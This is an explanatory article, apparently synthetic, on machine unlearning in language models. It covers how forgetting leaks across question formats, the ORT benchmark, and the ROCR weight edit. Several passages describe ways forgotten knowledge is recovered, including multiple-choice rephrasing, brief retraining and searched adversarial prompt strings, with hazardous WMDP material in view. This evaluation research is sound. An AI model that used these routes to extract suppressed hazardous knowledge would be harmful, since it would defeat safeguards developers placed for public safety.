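# How unlearning in language models depends on question format

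## Unlearning methods and the text they train on

Machine unlearning means changing a trained large language model's parameters so that it no longer shows a chosen piece of knowledge but keeps the rest. Most methods do this by training the model a little further on text about what it should forget. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) argue that the result depends heavily on how that text is written. In their example, a developer trains a model to forget that the novelist Stephen King was born in 1947. The model no longer gives the year when asked "When was Stephen King born?", but it still picks the letter for 1947 when the question is multiple choice.

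Ye and colleagues call this Form-Dependent Bias. "Form" means both the format of the task (a direct question, a sentence with a gap, or a multiple-choice problem) and the tokens in which the model has to give its answer.

Tokens are the units in which a language model reads and writes, sometimes whole words and sometimes pieces of words. The model represents each token by its own vector. A word written as one token and the same word written as several shorter tokens are therefore different objects to the model, even though a reader sees the same letters. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer $y$ after a prompt $x$ is the product of these steps:

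$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer already written. If the model assigns the first token of a two-token answer a probability of 0.9, and the second a probability of 0.8 given the first, the answer probability is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. Ye and colleagues measure forgetting by how far the correct answer's probability falls.

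Developers have several reasons to want a model to unlearn some of its training data. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) lists personal data that attackers can extract, copyrighted text, and knowledge that helps people do harm. European and Californian privacy laws also give people a right to have their data deleted. WMDP, a widely used benchmark, tests for expert knowledge useful for bioweapons and cyberattacks. Retraining the model from scratch without the unwanted data would be the clean solution, but it is too expensive for large models.

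Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge in the forget set while keeping the knowledge in the retain set. In older work on machine unlearning, the forget set was a list of training examples. A request such as "forget Stephen King" doesn't come with such a list, because nobody can find every document the model learned about King from. According to Qiu and colleagues, developers usually turn such a request into a collection of text samples about the person. The same fact can be worded in many ways, so developers have to choose which wordings to include.

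Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) built *RWKU*, a benchmark around 200 famous people, and had the model write the training samples itself. For running text, they asked it for a short biography, and it wrote, for example, that Stephen King was born on September 21, 1947, in Portland, Maine. For question-answer pairs, they had the model invent questions about the person and then replaced its answers with "I do not know the answer". Ye and colleagues built on this benchmark and tested four methods, two that train on question-answer pairs and two that train on running text.

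### Teaching refusal on question-answer pairs

Rejection Tuning (RT) is ordinary fine-tuning towards a new answer. Each example pairs a question $x$ about the target with a refusal $r$, and training minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{RT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log p_\theta(r \mid x)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training examples. The loss shrinks as the refusal becomes more probable after the question. *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark by Maini and colleagues about invented authors, used pairs of the same sort with a hundred wordings of the refusal. The true answer appears nowhere in the formula. Its probability drops only because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to one: a model that almost always starts its reply with "I" has little left over for "1947".

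Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) comes from work on fitting models to human preferences, and it needs a preferred and a rejected reply for every prompt. In the version that Ye and colleagues tested, the preferred reply is again a refusal $r$, and the rejected one is the model's original answer $y$. With $p_0$ for the model before unlearning and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(r \mid x)}{p_0(r \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

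The first fraction measures how much more probable the refusal has become since training began, and the second does the same for the original answer. The loss shrinks as the gap between them widens, and the constant $\beta$ controls how sharply. Unlike RT, DPO trains directly against the original answer, but only when that answer follows a question. The gap can also widen just because the refusal becomes more probable.

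Every training example uses a short factual question about King, so a model can lower the loss either by refusing whenever King is the subject or by refusing whenever a prompt looks like those questions. The training pairs alone don't favor one behavior over the other. If the model learns the second even in part, forgetting should be weaker on fill-in-the-blank prompts and weaker still on multiple-choice prompts that ask for a letter. The model should also refuse some questions about other people.

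Both signs already appeared in the results of Jin and colleagues, who scored replies from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct answer. On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, RT cut the score from 76.4 to 13.4 on direct questions, but only from 85.9 to 72.7 on fill-in-the-blank sentences. They also tested neighbouring facts that the model was supposed to keep, such as who plays Jack Torrance in the film of *The Shining*. On these facts, the score fell from 85.3 to 45.6 on questions, but only from 95.6 to 86.9 on fill-in-the-blank sentences. The pattern rests on one model, since RT barely changed the score in either format on the smaller Phi-3 Mini.

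### Lowering the probability of running text

Gradient Ascent (GA) reverses the training that gave the model its knowledge. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to make each next token of a text more probable. GA takes a text $s$ about the target, for instance the generated biography, and makes its tokens less probable by minimising

$$L_{\mathrm{GA}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\log p_\theta(s)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t})\Big]$$

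This loss has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. Training can therefore always lower the loss further. Halving a probability lowers it by about 0.69, whether the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25 or from one in a million to one in two million. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that GA, run on its own, soon reduces the model's general abilities to nothing and makes it write gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

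Their alternative, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), is DPO with the preferred reply taken out:

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(s)}{p_0(s)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The fraction compares the text's present probability with its original one. Even if the fraction falls to zero, the logarithm stops at $\log 1 = 0$, and that is the sense in which NPO is bounded and GA is not. The effect on training is easiest to see in the gradient, which for NPO is the GA gradient multiplied by a weight

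$$W = \frac{2\,p_\theta(s)^{\beta}}{p_\theta(s)^{\beta} + p_0(s)^{\beta}}$$

At the start the two probabilities are equal, so the weight is 1 and NPO takes the same step as GA. With $\beta = 1$, a text that has fallen to a tenth of its original probability gets a weight of 0.18, and one that has fallen to a hundredth gets 0.02, so NPO largely leaves alone what the model has already unlearned. The parameters still drift, but far more slowly than under GA. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple logistic classifier, the distance from the starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under GA and logarithmically under NPO. Both methods are still in regular use. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) takes them as representative and adds ordinary training on a retain set to limit the damage.

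GA and NPO push on the same tokens in a text, and this matters more for question format than how the two methods differ. NPO's weight changes only how hard the training pushes on each text.

In the biography, the token "1947" follows words like "born on September 21" (Ye and colleagues treat the year as a single token in their example), and GA and NPO make it less probable there. Running text has no question format that the suppression could become tied to, and a direct question and a fill-in-the-blank sentence both have that same token as their answer, so the suppression has a fair chance of reaching both. The answer to a multiple-choice problem is a letter such as "A", and the training never lowered the probability of "A" as an answer about King. If the model still connects King with 1947, and 1947 is among the options, it can write the correct letter. The same is largely true of a question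 that asks for the answer one character at a time, since the single characters are different tokens from the whole word.

This argument may not always hold. A training step changes parameters that many prompts share, so it might weaken the link between King and 1947 itself, and the model would then also lose the ability to pick the correct letter. Only testing can show how often that happens. Refusal training has the same token problem as GA and NPO, because it doesn't train on the option letters either.

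The results of Jin and colleagues fit the first half of the argument. On the same Llama model, GA lowered the fill-in-the-blank score by 54% and the direct-question score by 59%, while RT lowered them by 15% and 82%. Their DPO results may be more informative. DPO is used elsewhere to teach refusal, but Jin and colleagues trained with DPO on biographies, with a made-up one as the preferred text and the model's own account as the rejected one. The scores fell by 46% and 50%, so forgetting was fairly even across these two formats. This suggests that the unevenness comes more from the training text than from the loss. The evidence is suggestive at best, because an invented life story also differs from a refusal in what it teaches, and the experiment had another purpose.

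### Who asks the questions, and what earlier work had found

Ye and colleagues assume a user who can prompt the model and read its replies but cannot access its parameters, as with a commercial chatbot. This user wants the forgotten knowledge and asks for it in plain language, in whatever format comes to mind. The user does not perturb the prompt or use software to search for one that works. Ye and colleagues call this a very weak adversary, which seems right, since even a student who turns a question into a quiz would qualify. Unlearning that fails against this user is unlikely to work against a more determined one. The evaluators in their tests use answer probabilities, but the user sees only the model's text.

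They took this standard partly from *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which argues that unlearning benchmarks are weak measures of progress. Thaker and colleagues made small, harmless changes to popular benchmarks and found that the reported successes no longer held. When they put two questions into one prompt, one about an author the model should forget and one about an author it should keep, a model trained with a DPO-style method refused both. When they replaced one wrong option in general-knowledge questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the unlearning data, a model unlearned by another method lost 28% of its accuracy, while the original model mostly did slightly better than before. Citing other researchers' experiments, they also warned that unlearned information can reappear when the query format changes, for example from sentence completion to multiple choice.

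The main study, *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024), examined a version of Llama 2 that Eldan and Russinovich had trained in 2023 to forget the Harry Potter books. They had trained it on passages in which generic words replaced the names and terms of the series. To test it, Eldan and Russinovich had the model continue Potter-related text and GPT-4 grade how familiar with the books it seemed, and it scored 77% below the original model. Lynch and colleagues asked trivia questions instead. On questions with two options, the gap between the models shrank greatly, and on short-answer questions the supposedly unlearned model did better than the original. They suspected that the familiarity score overstated the forgetting, because a high score requires text full of Potter terms, which the training had taught the model to avoid. The study covered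 only one model and one set of books, but the forgetting held when the model continued text, as in training, and nearly vanished when it answered questions.

Until then the discussion had been about task formats. Ye and colleagues extended it to the tokens of the answer and named two kinds of failure. In cross-task transfer failure, forgetting weakens as the question format moves further from the training format, as one would expect of refusal training. In unseen token generalization failure, forgetting weakens when the answer requires tokens that unlearning never suppressed. This second failure can affect GA and NPO even though they don't use the question format. The distinction shaped their benchmark, ORT, which tests a model on the same facts in four formats, and their proposed remedy, Rank-One Concept Redirection, which changes how the model represents King.

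## How much knowledge leaks through other question formats

Ye and colleagues built the Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Robustness Testing (ORT) to measure how far forgetting carries over from one question format to another. It reuses the people and questions from RWKU, for which Jin and colleagues chose 200 people by the page views of their Wikipedia articles. They had GPT-4 write questions from the articles and kept only those that Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters answered correctly. This filter matters because forgetting can only be measured on facts the model knew before unlearning.

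RWKU has 2,879 direct questions and 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences about these people. ORT adds a counterpart in another format for each, bringing the forget set to 12,294 items. It doubles RWKU's 11,379 questions about neighbouring facts in the same way, for a retain set of 22,758. Jin and colleagues drew those facts from pages linked in each person's Wikipedia article, so they are closely related to the target and unlearning can easily damage them.

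For the fact that Stephen King is an author, prompts in the four formats could look like this:

| Format | Prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple QA | What is Stephen King's profession? | author |
| Subtoken QA | What is Stephen King's profession? Spell the answer one letter at a time. | a, u, t, h, o, r |
| Fill-in-the-blank | Stephen King is an American ___. | author |
| Multiple choice | Stephen King is an American ___. A. painter B. author C. senator D. violinist | B |

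The subtoken items cover the same facts as the simple questions, and the multiple-choice items cover the same facts as the fill-in-the-blank sentences. Only the format differs within each pair, so a difference in forgetting can't be explained by some facts being harder to erase than others. Comparing simple questions with multiple-choice items is less controlled, because both the facts and the format change.

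Ye and colleagues ran GA, NPO, RT and DPO on two open models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. They had the model unlearn the first 100 people, one at a time. They trained for five passes over the text using LoRA, a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

Unlearning with LoRA removes less of the target knowledge than training all the weights, but it also does less damage to related knowledge. When Jin and colleagues ran NPO on Llama 3, the direct-question score fell from 76.4 to 64.3 with LoRA and to 21.0 when they trained all the weights. The score on neighbouring questions fell from 85.3 to 82.2 with LoRA and to 69.9 with all the weights trained. A developer who trained harder than Ye and colleagues would probably see less leakage than they report, and more damage elsewhere.

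### Forgetting in the four formats

The relative reduction compares the average probability of the correct answer before and after unlearning:

$$R = 1 - \frac{\bar p_\theta}{\bar p_0}$$

RT, for example, lowered Llama's average on simple QA from 46.06% to 19.29%, a relative reduction of 58.12%. The remaining 41.88% of the original probability is the leakage. These are the reductions that Ye and colleagues measured on the forget set, in percent, with a minus sign where the probability rose:

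| Model and method | Simple QA | Subtoken QA | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GA | 42.47 | 14.62 | 48.95 | 20.03 |
| Llama, NPO | 46.81 | 17.33 | 53.37 | 19.63 |
| Llama, RT | 58.12 | 19.23 | 34.03 | 5.67 |
| Llama, DPO | 48.89 | 11.63 | 27.32 | 4.45 |
| Mistral, GA | 42.50 | 54.78 | 41.21 | 3.04 |
| Mistral, NPO | 53.13 | 79.51 | 55.17 | 3.50 |
| Mistral, RT | 33.13 | −3.21 | 24.48 | 11.41 |
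| Mistral, DPO | 36.23 | 51.42 | 38.07 | 10.84 |

Unlearning most clearly fails to transfer across question formats with RT and DPO, the two methods that teach refusal on question-answer pairs. On Llama, RT has the best result of the four methods on simple QA, but it drops to 34.03% on fill-in-the-blank and 5.67% on multiple choice, which leaves more than 94% of the correct letter's original probability. DPO's results decline in the same order. The change of facts could explain part of the drop from simple QA to fill-in-the-blank, but not the drop from fill-in-the-blank to multiple choice.

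Mistral fits this pattern less closely. Both refusal methods again do far worse on multiple choice than on simple QA and fill-in-the-blank, but DPO does slightly better on fill-in-the-blank than on simple QA, even though its training used questions. The evidence therefore only partly supports the idea that forgetting weakens steadily as the question format becomes less like the training format.

GA and NPO train on running text, and on both models they lower performance on simple QA and fill-in-the-blank questions by similar amounts. Both methods show unseen token generalization failure. On Llama, GA's reduction falls from 48.95% to 20.03% when the answer becomes a letter label, and from 42.47% to 14.62% when the model has to spell it. NPO's results are similar. Across these four comparisons, 34% to 41% of the reduction carries over to the new tokens. On Mistral, hardly any carries over to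 multiple choice.

The two failures are harder to tell apart for RT and DPO. RT's reduction on Llama falls from 58.12% on simple QA to 19.23% on subtoken QA, although both formats are questions. The training did not affect the single letters, so this could be a token problem. But an instruction to spell the answer also makes the prompt look less like the questions on which the model learned to refuse, and ORT changes both the answer tokens and this resemblance at once.

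### Damage to knowledge the model should keep

A fall in the probability of forget-set answers only counts as unlearning if it is larger than the fall elsewhere. The reductions on the retain set, where a low number is good, were as follows:

| Model and method | Simple QA | Subtoken QA | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GA | 8.43 | 4.22 | 20.98 | 8.35 |
| Llama, NPO | 6.35 | 5.32 | 21.27 | 6.92 |
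| Llama, RT | 48.11 | 13.91 | 29.11 | 5.29 |
| Llama, DPO | 33.03 | 6.07 | 20.42 | 1.20 |
| Mistral, GA | 16.12 | 41.51 | 15.99 | 1.20 |
| Mistral, NPO | 27.39 | 71.56 | 31.61 | 0.76 |
| Mistral, RT | 13.49 | −7.43 | 35.37 | 12.19 |
| Mistral, DPO | 15.76 | 45.35 | 29.06 | 11.04 |

RT's lead on simple QA mostly disappears. On Llama it cut the answers it was meant to remove by 58.12% and the answers it was meant to keep by 48.11%, a difference of only 10 percentage points. For NPO the difference is about 40 points. Ye and colleagues read the replies and found that the models sometimes refused questions unrelated to the target, as if refusal depended on how the question looked.

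The multiple-choice results support that reading. In this format, the effects of refusal training were hardly specific to the person the model was supposed to forget. On Llama, RT lowered the correct letter's probability by 5.67% for target facts and 5.29% for retained ones. On Mistral, both RT and DPO harmed retained facts slightly more than target facts.

The retain set weakens the most impressive forget-set result, NPO's 79.51% reduction on Mistral's subtoken questions, because the same training cut correct answers to retained subtoken questions by 71.56%. Ye and colleagues attribute this to a general loss of ability, and the raw values support them, with Mistral's average on the retained items falling from 26.79% to 7.62%. GA and DPO have the same problem to a lesser degree. The spelling evidence for unseen token generalization failure therefore comes only from Llama, while the multiple-choice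 evidence comes from both models.

Ye and colleagues also ran general tests, including MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects), TruthfulQA (multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions) and TriviaQA (trivia questions with free-form answers). RT and DPO barely changed scores on the two multiple-choice tests but clearly lowered them on TriviaQA. This suggests that side damage also depends on format, and that a developer who checks an unlearned model only on MMLU could miss it.

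The TriviaQA result is less certain, however, because RT with LoRA raised Llama 3's TriviaQA score from 53.5 to 58.2 in Jin and colleagues' experiments. Both groups put six worked examples in the prompt and used the same kind of score, so the difference probably comes from details of the training. The losses on ORT's retained questions don't depend on the TriviaQA result.

### The guessing floor in multiple choice

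A relative reduction counts forgetting as complete only when the probability of the correct answer falls to zero. But on a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that knew nothing about King and still followed the instructions would give the correct letter a probability of about 25%. Llama started at 71.48%, so complete forgetting would be a reduction of only 65%.

It is fairer to ask what share of the above-chance part disappeared. With $k$ options, that is

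$$R_{\text{adj}} = \frac{\bar p_0 - \bar p_\theta}{\bar p_0 - 1/k}$$

GA lowered Llama's average from 71.48% to 57.16%, a drop of 14.32 points. With $k = 4$, the largest possible drop is 46.48 points, so GA removed about 31% of what it could have. The corresponding figure is about 30% for NPO, 9% for RT and 7% for DPO. On Mistral, GA and NPO still removed only about 5%, while RT and DPO removed 17% to 18%.

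The correction shrinks GA's gap on Llama between fill-in-the-blank and multiple choice from 29 points to 18, so the chance floor accounts for a good part of the apparent failure there. It changes RT's gap little, and it can't change how the methods rank on a given model because it multiplies all their reductions by the same factor. The result depends a good deal on the number of options. If there were two, GA would have removed two thirds of Llama's above-chance accuracy.

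The 25% floor in multiple choice isn't a hard limit either. A model that refuses to answer can score below it by pushing the probability of every letter towards zero, and a model that can rule out silly options will stay above it without knowing the answer. The other formats also have floors, since even a model that had never come across King might guess "author" for a famous American. These floors are probably much lower than the one in multiple choice, but the adjusted figures are still approximate.

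### What spelling and wording do to the score

A different worry with subtoken QA is that predictable letters might hide the forgetting. Once the model has "a-u-t-h", for example, it can easily predict the rest of "author" from English spelling alone.

Letters that are easy to predict don't hide the reduction, because Ye and colleagues multiply the token probabilities without adjusting for length. If the last two letters have a probability close to 1 both before and after unlearning, they change both averages by nearly the same factor, which cancels out of the ratio. A length-adjusted score, which takes the $n$-th root of the product for an answer of $n$ tokens, would shrink GA's 14.62% reduction on Llama to less than 3% for a six-letter answer.

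Without the adjustment, small losses compound. If training makes a model 10% less sure of every letter for reasons unrelated to King, a six-letter answer loses 47% of its probability, while a one-token answer loses 10%. This may partly explain why Mistral's subtoken results collapsed on both the forget set and the retain set. The comparison is cleaner on Llama, where the original model gave the spelled answer almost the same average probability as the ordinary one (42.48% against 46.06%). The guessing floor should also be similar in the two formats, since spelling a guessed word is the same guess. Llama's fall from 42.47% to 14.62% under GA is probably better evidence for unseen token generalization failure than anything in the multiple-choice column.

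That starting value of 46.06% is oddly low, given that Jin and colleagues selected questions Llama 3 answers correctly. This is probably because a correct reply adds nothing to the score if it doesn't start with the expected token, as when the model begins with "Stephen King is a novelist". Unlearning can then lower the score by changing how the model phrases its replies, without removing what it knows.

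An answer's probability can also fall while the model's written answers barely change. RT with LoRA lowered Llama's fill-in-the-blank probability by 34.03% on ORT, but when Jin and colleagues scored the text the model wrote for the same kind of item, the score fell only from 85.9 to 85.4. Training settings may account for some of the difference. But an answer whose probability falls from 90% to 60% is still the model's most likely reply, so a user would notice no change. The averages also don't show how the loss is spread. A one-fifth reduction might mean that every answer became a little less likely, or that the model lost a fifth of the answers and kept the rest.

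### Scoring the letter or the answer text

Researchers commonly score multiple-choice questions in two ways, which *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) calls lettered and cloze scoring. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists all the options, and the model's answer is the letter to which it assigns the highest probability. In cloze scoring, the prompt omits the list, and the evaluator appends each option to the question separately and takes the one whose text the model rates most probable. ORT uses lettered scoring. Cloze scoring would turn its multiple-choice items into something close to fill-in-the-blank questions, scored on the same answer tokens that GA and NPO had suppressed.

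The choice of question format can reverse a verdict on unlearning. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed this on the biology questions of WMDP in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They took models that had unlearned this material and trained them briefly on harmless data to see whether the knowledge would return. Accuracy tended to recover to the original model's level when scored by letter, but not when scored by the text of the answers, particularly for models unlearned with NPO. They also used software to search for a string of tokens that brings back forgotten answers when placed before the question. With that string, accuracy was 53.9% by letter and 26.3% when the model had to write the answer out.

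On the account of Ye and colleagues, unlearning suppresses the answer tokens, so a model can still show its knowledge when it answers with letters. Feng and colleagues are more suspicious of the letter answers, because the attack itself may supply them. To test this, they trained a copy of a small Llama model on the test questions, searched for a string that worked on the copy, and then gave that string to the original model. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, although it had not undergone any unlearning.

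This objection is weak against ORT, where the evaluators neither retrained the unlearned models nor searched for strings. But a multiple-choice prompt does include the correct answer among its options, so the model only has to recognise it. How much this matters depends on what the user can already guess. Anyone can list the plausible birth years of a living novelist and try them four at a time, but few people could write four candidate steps for a dangerous procedure they don't understand.

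Even when answers are scored by letter, the result depends on the scoring rule. Feng and colleagues searched for short additions to the prompt that would draw out the correct answer, and counted how often these additions worked under three rules. When the correct letter had to score higher than just the other letters, NPO and RMU (a method that disrupts the model's internal representations of unwanted text) looked only slightly better than no unlearning. When it had to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, both looked much better. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU reduced the success rate but NPO raised it above the original model's.

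ORT's letter probabilities are closer to the rule that counts the whole vocabulary, since any probability that moves from the letters to other tokens counts as forgetting. A user who makes these models answer with a letter might therefore get more knowledge out of them than ORT's figures suggest. The result for written answers is also a reason not to treat multiple choice as the strictest test in every case. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) likewise found that multiple-choice questions alone can overstate how well unlearning worked, and recommends also assessing what the model writes.

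Feng and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report a matrix of leakage across formats instead of a single score. ORT nearly provides one, but each of its methods was trained on only one kind of text. Separating the effect of the method from the effect of the text would require training each method on both kinds.

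## Rank-One Concept Redirection, the authors' remedy

Nobody can list every way someone might ask about Stephen King, so adding more question formats to the training text can't cover them all. Ye and colleagues instead targeted the concept that the question is about, because it stays the same across formats. The model has to recognise King to answer a question about him in any format. If it took his name to mean someone else, it should give wrong answers in every format, including those the developer never thought of.

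Rank-One Concept Redirection (ROCR) edits a few weight matrices to redirect the model from one concept to another. It needs no training because a formula gives the edit directly. In the paper's example, the edited model processes "Stephen King" much as if the prompt had said "Donald Trump".

### Where a model recognises a name

Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B each process text through a stack of 32 layers. The model keeps a vector for every token, called the hidden state, and each layer adds to it. Within a layer, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the MLP as a weight matrix that expands the vector, a filter, and a second weight matrix that shrinks the vector back to its original size. Researchers often treat the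 second matrix as a lookup table that takes the filtered vector as a key and returns what the model associates with it.

ROCR relies on an account of how models recall facts. According to *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), MLPs in the lower layers add facts to the hidden state of the subject until it holds many attributes. Attention then extracts the one needed to complete the prompt. In "Stephen King was born in", King's profession, nationality and birth year would gather at "King", the last token of the name. Because these models process text from left to right, a list of options after the name can't change that hidden state, which is a good reason to edit there.

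Later work mostly supports this account. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) measured the layer at which each part of a factual prompt begins to control the output at the final token. The relation (such as "born in") took effect in the middle layers and the entity only in the late ones, so an edit in the early layers acts before either does. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) searched a 28-layer model for single neurons tied to particular entities, and for 99% of the entities the best candidate was in layers 0 to 5. In 131 of 200 cases, suppressing the neuron impaired recall of its entity and had little effect on other entities. In the other 69, recognition may be spread over many neurons, or the search may have picked the wrong one.

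The account may not hold for every model family. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that attention in the earliest layers of Qwen-based models contributes more to factual recall than the MLPs do. Ye and colleagues tested only Llama and Mistral, and an edit to the MLPs might be less effective on Qwen.

### How ROCR calculates the edit

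ROCR starts by running five sentences that contain the name through the model and averaging the key vectors at the last token of the name. The average, $k_f$, depends less on the surrounding words than any single key would. ROCR then takes the hidden state $h_f$ for King and the hidden state $h_t$ for the substitute, and subtracts one from the other:

$$R = h_t - h_f$$

Adding $R$ to the model's representation of King would turn it into the representation of Trump. The task is to find a matrix $\Delta$ that, when added to the MLP's second matrix $W$, produces this shift for King's key and leaves the output for other keys unchanged.

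For the second requirement, Ye and colleagues collected activations from 100,000 Wikipedia entries and built a projection $P$ from them. Multiplying a vector by $P$ removes the part that lies in directions these activations use. For a retained key $k_0$ this leaves nothing, so $P k_0 = 0$, and any update of the form $\Delta = MP$ has no effect on it. AlphaEdit, a method for correcting facts in a model, protects other knowledge with the same kind of projection. The best $M$ minimises

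$$\lVert M P k_f - R \rVert^2 + \lVert M P \rVert^2$$

The first term is small when King's representation moves by the intended amount, and the second keeps the edit small. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Delta = R\,k_f^{\top} P\,\left(I + k_f k_f^{\top} P\right)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Inverting a matrix with thousands of rows would take a lot of computation, but here it isn't necessary. Write $s$ for the number $k_f^{\top} P k_f$. Then

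$$k_f^{\top} P\,\left(I + k_f k_f^{\top} P\right) = (1+s)\,k_f^{\top} P$$

so multiplying $k_f^{\top} P$ by the inverse just divides it by $1+s$. The update becomes

$$\Delta = \frac{R\,k_f^{\top} P}{1 + k_f^{\top} P k_f}$$

This is a column vector times a row vector, which makes a matrix of rank one and gives the method its name.

A case with two dimensions shows what the formula does. Let $k_f = (2,1)$, let the only retained key be $k_0 = (0,1)$, and let the intended shift be $R = (5,0)$. The projection has to remove the second coordinate, so $P = \mathrm{diag}(1,0)$ and $P k_f = (2,0)$. This gives $s = 4$ and

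$$\Delta = \frac{1}{5}\begin{pmatrix}5\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The output for King's key moves by $\Delta k_f = (4,0)$, which is 80% of the intended shift, and the output for the retained key doesn't change.

In general, the edit achieves a fraction $s/(1+s)$ of the shift, where $s$ is the squared length of the part of King's key that lies outside the protected directions. This fraction is always less than 1, so the edit always falls short. With $k_f = (0.5, 1)$, $s$ would be 0.25 and the edit would achieve only 20% of the shift. A name whose key resembles those of ordinary text is therefore hard to redirect.

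The protection is also less complete in a real model than in this example. Keys in Llama3-8B have 14,336 entries, and 100,000 activations would normally span all 14,336 dimensions, leaving no free direction. The projection therefore has to treat a direction as free if the Wikipedia activations have only small components along it, so retained knowledge can still shift a little.

ROCR applies the update at layers 4 to 6. Since $P$ depends on the model and the Wikipedia sample but not on King, a developer can reuse it for another person. An edit took 21 seconds in the tests, while DPO took up to 40 minutes.

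### How even the forgetting is

On Llama, ROCR lowered the probability of the correct answer by 71.47% on simple QA, more than any of the four training methods. Its weakest format was multiple choice, at 24.50%. The table compares the best and worst of the four ORT formats for each method on Llama, with all figures in percent except the gap, which is in percentage points:

| Method | Best format | Worst format | Gap | Worst as share of best | Largest loss on retain set |
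|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCR | 71.47 (simple QA) | 24.50 (multiple choice) | 47 | 34 | at most 7.82 |
| GA | 48.95 (fill-in-the-blank) | 14.62 (subtoken QA) | 34 | 30 | 20.98 |
| NPO | 53.37 (fill-in-the-blank) | 17.33 (subtoken QA) | 36 | 32 | 21.27 |
| RT | 58.12 (simple QA) | 5.67 (multiple choice) | 52 | 10 | 48.11 |
| DPO | 48.89 (simple QA) | 4.45 (multiple choice) | 44 | 9 | 33.03 |

ROCR produces more forgetting than the other methods in every question format, but whether its forgetting is more even across formats depends on the measure. The gap between its best and worst formats is wider in percentage points than those of GA, NPO and DPO. The ratio of its worst result to its best is higher than any other method's, but only two points above NPO's.

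ROCR's clearest advantage is that it does little damage to other knowledge. It never lowered performance on the knowledge it was meant to keep by more than 7.82%, while each training method lowered it by more than 20% in at least one format on Llama. The main exception to ROCR's lead on Mistral was fill-in-the-blank, where NPO lowered performance on the target knowledge by 55.17%, more than ROCR did, but also lowered it on the retained knowledge by 31.61%.

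On multiple-choice questions, ROCR lowered the average probability of the correct letter only from 71.48% to about 54%, which doesn't fit well with the theory behind the method. ROCR doesn't train on any question format or answer tokens, so its forgetting shouldn't depend on them. If the model represented King as Trump, it should be no more likely to choose King's birth year than a person who had never heard of King. Guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, which accounts for part of the remaining probability, but ROCR removed only about 38% of the probability above that level, compared with 31% for GA.

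Several things could explain the remainder. The shift always falls short of its target, and a weakened memory of King may be enough to recognise the right answer in a list. The model may also infer the answer from the rest of the sentence. Or some information about King may reach later layers by a route the edit doesn't affect, such as the first three layers or the token "Stephen". Testing the edited model on the same facts with and without a list of options would help distinguish these explanations.

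### What to put in the concept's place

King and Trump are both American men born a year apart, so even a perfect redirection would leave the model right about King's nationality and only one year off on his birth year. If the substitute were another novelist, the model would still get King's profession right. A developer therefore has to pick a substitute who differs from the target in the facts that matter, which takes some knowledge of what people will ask.

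Using a real person as the substitute has one technical advantage, because the later layers can already process that person's hidden state. Ye and colleagues report that ROCR's output reads naturally. They also describe variants that redirect the concept to random noise or to a refusal.

Work on a related method gives some reason to be wary of noise. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied where unlearning should move a model's representations. It examined RMU, which pushes representations of hazardous text towards a random target. The unlearned model scored 56.4% on MMLU, but only 29.4% when a question about hazardous material came before each MMLU question. In one example, it could no longer name the green pigment in plants after a preface that mentioned biosecurity. The paper's own method, which pulls the representations towards those of harmless text, scored 56.6% without the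 added questions and 43.0% with them. Ling and colleagues didn't test ROCR, and RMU changes the model by training. But their results suggest that moving representations towards ones the model already uses does less harm to neighbouring questions than moving them towards a random target.

The refusal variant also matters because, with Trump as the substitute, the edited model fluently states falsehoods about a real person. It could tell users that Stephen King ran for president, or attribute a politician's lawsuits to him. ORT counts this as successful forgetting because its score uses only the probability of the correct answer. Someone who had asked for their personal data to be deleted would probably have a new complaint about these falsehoods. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by redirecting the unwanted data to regions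 where the model responds that it can't answer.

### Questions that leave out the name

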